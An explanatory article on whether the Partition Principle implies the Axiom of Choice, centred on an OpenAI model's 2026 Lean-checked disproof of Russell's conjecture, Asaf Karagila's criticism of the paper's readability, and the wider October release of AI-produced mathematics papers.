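1. For each b in B, use the axiom to pick one member of A that f sends to b, and call it g(b).
2. Since f(g(b)) = b, different members of B get different members of A, so g is one-to-one.

The principle that a set cannot be divided into more pieces than it has members can fail without the Axiom of Choice, even though it sounds obvious. For example, the number line can be divided so that two points are in the same piece exactly when the distance between them is a fraction. In some universes of sets where the Axiom of Choice is false, this produces more pieces than the line has points.

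In *On the Partition Principle*, Karagila traces the principle to Burali-Forti, who claimed in the late nineteenth century that a collection of sets never has more members than the sets have between them. Bertrand Russell noted that this can fail when the sets overlap. For example, the set {1, 2, 3} has eight subsets, but they have only three members between them. Felix Bernstein used the principle in 1901, and a year later Beppo Levi stated it explicitly to point out the problem with Bernstein's proof. Ernst Zermelo then gave it as one of his reasons for adopting the Axiom of Choice. In 1906, Russell conjectured that the two are equivalent.

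### Why the converse stayed open for over a century

Deriving the Axiom of Choice from the Partition Principle would require turning g into a rule that chooses a member of each piece. But g only matches each piece with some member of the set, which may belong to a different piece.

Still, the principle gets surprisingly far. Russell's well-known example of the need for an axiom is an infinite collection of pairs of socks. Suppose the pairs have numbers but nothing distinguishes the two socks in a pair. The Partition Principle lets us choose one from each pair anyway:

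1. Consider every finite list that takes one sock from each of the first n pairs, for any n. There are 2ⁿ such lists of length n.
2. Sending each list to its length maps these lists onto the counting numbers. So by the Partition Principle, there is a one-to-one function from the counting numbers into the lists, which is an endless sequence of different lists.
3. Only finitely many lists have any given length, so the sequence contains lists as long as we like.
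4. To choose from pair n, find the first list in the sequence that reaches pair n, and take the sock it gives.

Set theorists also knew that the principle implies choice for any collection that can be arranged in a well-ordered sequence, even one that continues past the finite numbers. To prove Russell wrong, they therefore needed a universe where choice fails only for collections that can't be arranged this way, and where, whenever a function maps one set onto another, there is still a one-to-one function from the second set into the first. This ruled out any universe in which choice fails for the socks.

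Set theorists usually build a universe without the Axiom of Choice by using a symmetric extension. They start from a universe that satisfies the axiom, add new sets, and keep only those that stay the same under enough rearrangements of the new material. Swapping the two socks in a pair changes a choice of socks but not the collection of pairs, so the construction keeps the collection and leaves out the choice. For the same reason, it can leave out one-to-one functions that the Partition Principle requires. Putting one back may bring in new sets and new functions between them, and the principle then requires one-to-one functions for these too. The repairs have to continue until no required function is missing, without bringing back the choice that was left out.

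People had claimed success before. In October 2020, a preprint offered a proof based on a new foundation for mathematics called Flow. Karagila kept a public diary, *Flow and the Partition Principle* (2020), as he read the preprint. After two weeks he reported that its authors were "back to the drawing board" and said he would continue his own attempt to prove the same theorem by more traditional methods. Gilson made another attempt in *Partition Principle without Choice via Symmetric Iterations and Sheaf-Toposes* (2025), which he withdrew in January 2026. That month he also announced a different construction in *Iterating PP-packages without Choice* (2026), but in October 2026 Karagila's public list of problems still offered a bottle of whisky for a solution.

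### Karagila's reply

OpenAI's model disproved Russell's conjecture by proving that the Partition Principle does not imply the Axiom of Choice. The company published the proof on 6 October as a preprint with a large file of Lean code. Two days later, in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) explained why he would not send the whisky.

He took a brief look at the preprint and found the writing muddled, but he doesn't say that the proof is wrong. He didn't look at the Lean code because he knows little about Lean. He thought the terminology was slightly off, and he didn't expect the paper to prove some of its results, such as Lemmas 7.4 and 8.1. It cited one of his papers as a basic introduction to symmetric extensions, but he would have chosen a different reference. It also cited at least three sets of unpublished lecture notes, including his own for a proposition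 that he is certain appears in published papers.

Karagila has worked on the Axiom of Choice for over 15 years. He says he can normally skim a paper on the subject and see what the authors did or were trying to do, but he could not with this one. He thinks a journal should reject it without sending it to referees, much as the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society* would reject a paper in Swedish, because authors are responsible for making their work accessible.

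He also objects to what OpenAI expects of experts. He has papers to finish and PhD students to supervise, and he compares the release to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with requests until it stops working. He thinks OpenAI could have asked a few mathematicians for advice on the writing.

Karagila's assessment is weak evidence because he looked only briefly at a long paper and was angry when he wrote. He had also been trying to prove the theorem himself, which could have made him less generous, but also gave him more reason than almost anyone to want to understand the proof. In 2020 he spent two weeks on a paper that turned out to be wrong, but he wouldn't do the same for one whose proof came with Lean code. One difference is that in 2020 somebody had to read the paper to find out whether the theorem was true. By 2026 Lean could check that, so the only reason left to read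 the paper was to understand the method, and the writing made that hard.

OpenAI partly accepts the criticism. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it commits to improving the citations and exposition in future releases and to funding workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

### The rest of the October release

The Partition Principle paper was one of 722 that OpenAI released, on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Karagila complained that OpenAI could speak modestly of "progress" while everyone else reported "solutions". These figures give him some support, since more than a third of the problems don't have a full solution.

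*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so nobody outside the company can check how much mathematical guidance the prompts for most of the others contained.

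Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) are counterexamples. In August, Gowers noted that almost all the most famous problems LLMs had solved were solved with examples or counterexamples. The two logic results fit that pattern better than the October results as a whole. Freitag and Mutchnik's structure is called a counterexample. The other result shows that one principle doesn't imply another, which is usually done by building a universe where the first is true and the second is false.

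Another October paper combines logic and number theory. It concerns equations built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The natural way to extend this result to fractions was to define the whole numbers within the fractions by a suitable kind of formula, but nobody could find one. OpenAI's model proved in 62 pages that no algorithm works for fractions either, without needing such a definition. The proof depends on new results in two other papers from the same release, so an expert would have to read all three to understand it.

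By 8 October, OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 repairs and consider that normal for mathematics at the frontier. OpenAI then had Lean proofs for 300 main results, compared with 719 remaining manuscripts (about 42%), and said it would add more. In its notes, OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

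Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November, several AI results without Lean proofs had needed retracting, but none with one had. The October withdrawals add little evidence that Lean proofs are more reliable, because they all came from one sign error. Since 58% of the papers lacked Lean proofs, a single error would more likely than not have occurred among those papers even if Lean made no difference. A better reason to trust the Lean proofs is that Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign.

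The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) condemned the whole exercise, partly because an advisory group on mathematics and AI had asked companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI says it consulted that group and drew on its recommendations for how to release the results. The statement also complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Hardy was amazed by the unexpected formulas of Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician, and Aaronson thought the complaint was like Hardy asking him who had requested them.

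### Correct, understandable and useful

OpenAI's Lean code shows that the theorem is true. It doesn't show whether a mathematician can follow the proof or whether having it helps with anyone's research, so it doesn't contradict Karagila's post.

The authors' account of their work on the counterexample to the stable forking conjecture mentions no such code. Readers have to rely on the two specialists who wrote out the arguments, and on their own ability to follow them. For the Partition Principle, readers can rely on Lean without following the proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the right theorem, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

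How understandable an AI proof is also depends on the reader. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative" and recognised a favourite trick of his own in both. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the solved problems, had only glanced at the papers, but thought the writing varied wildly in quality and the proofs would take months to check and digest. So Karagila's experience with one paper may not be typical of the release, though he wasn't alone in his complaint.

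Set theorists can use the answer to Russell's question without understanding its proof. If they derive something from the Partition Principle, they now know that the derivation uses less than the full Axiom of Choice. But the obvious next questions are about the new universe, such as which other weak forms of choice are true there. Answering them probably requires knowing how the AI model built that universe, which no one has yet explained clearly.

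Karagila thinks the authors should do the work of explaining. A month earlier, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, made a similar point about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, calling turning more than 100 pages of AI output into a proper article "monumental and thankless". Freitag and Mutchnik did this work for their own result because they had chosen the question and wanted the answer, whereas Karagila would have been doing it for a company that hadn't consulted him.

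Researchers also need access to a model before it can help with their own questions. Xiaolei Wu, another mathematician who responded to the release, had often asked ChatGPT about a famous problem concerning an infinite group called Thompson's group F. OpenAI's internal model solved the problem. Wu guessed that he hadn't had the newest model or enough computing time. In October OpenAI was still working on releasing the internal model, so neither Wu nor Hamkins could have used it. Freitag, by contrast, used an ordinary ChatGPT account.

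### Navier–Stokes and Riemann

AI models also solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics that autumn. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to The Next Web, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. OpenAI later published it with Lean code. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports the dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished research. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that a simple formula predicts the number of primes below x with an error of roughly √x at most. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the error is at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that limits the error to about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis limits it to about 10¹². On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced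 that Anthropic's models had proved a generalised form of the full hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.
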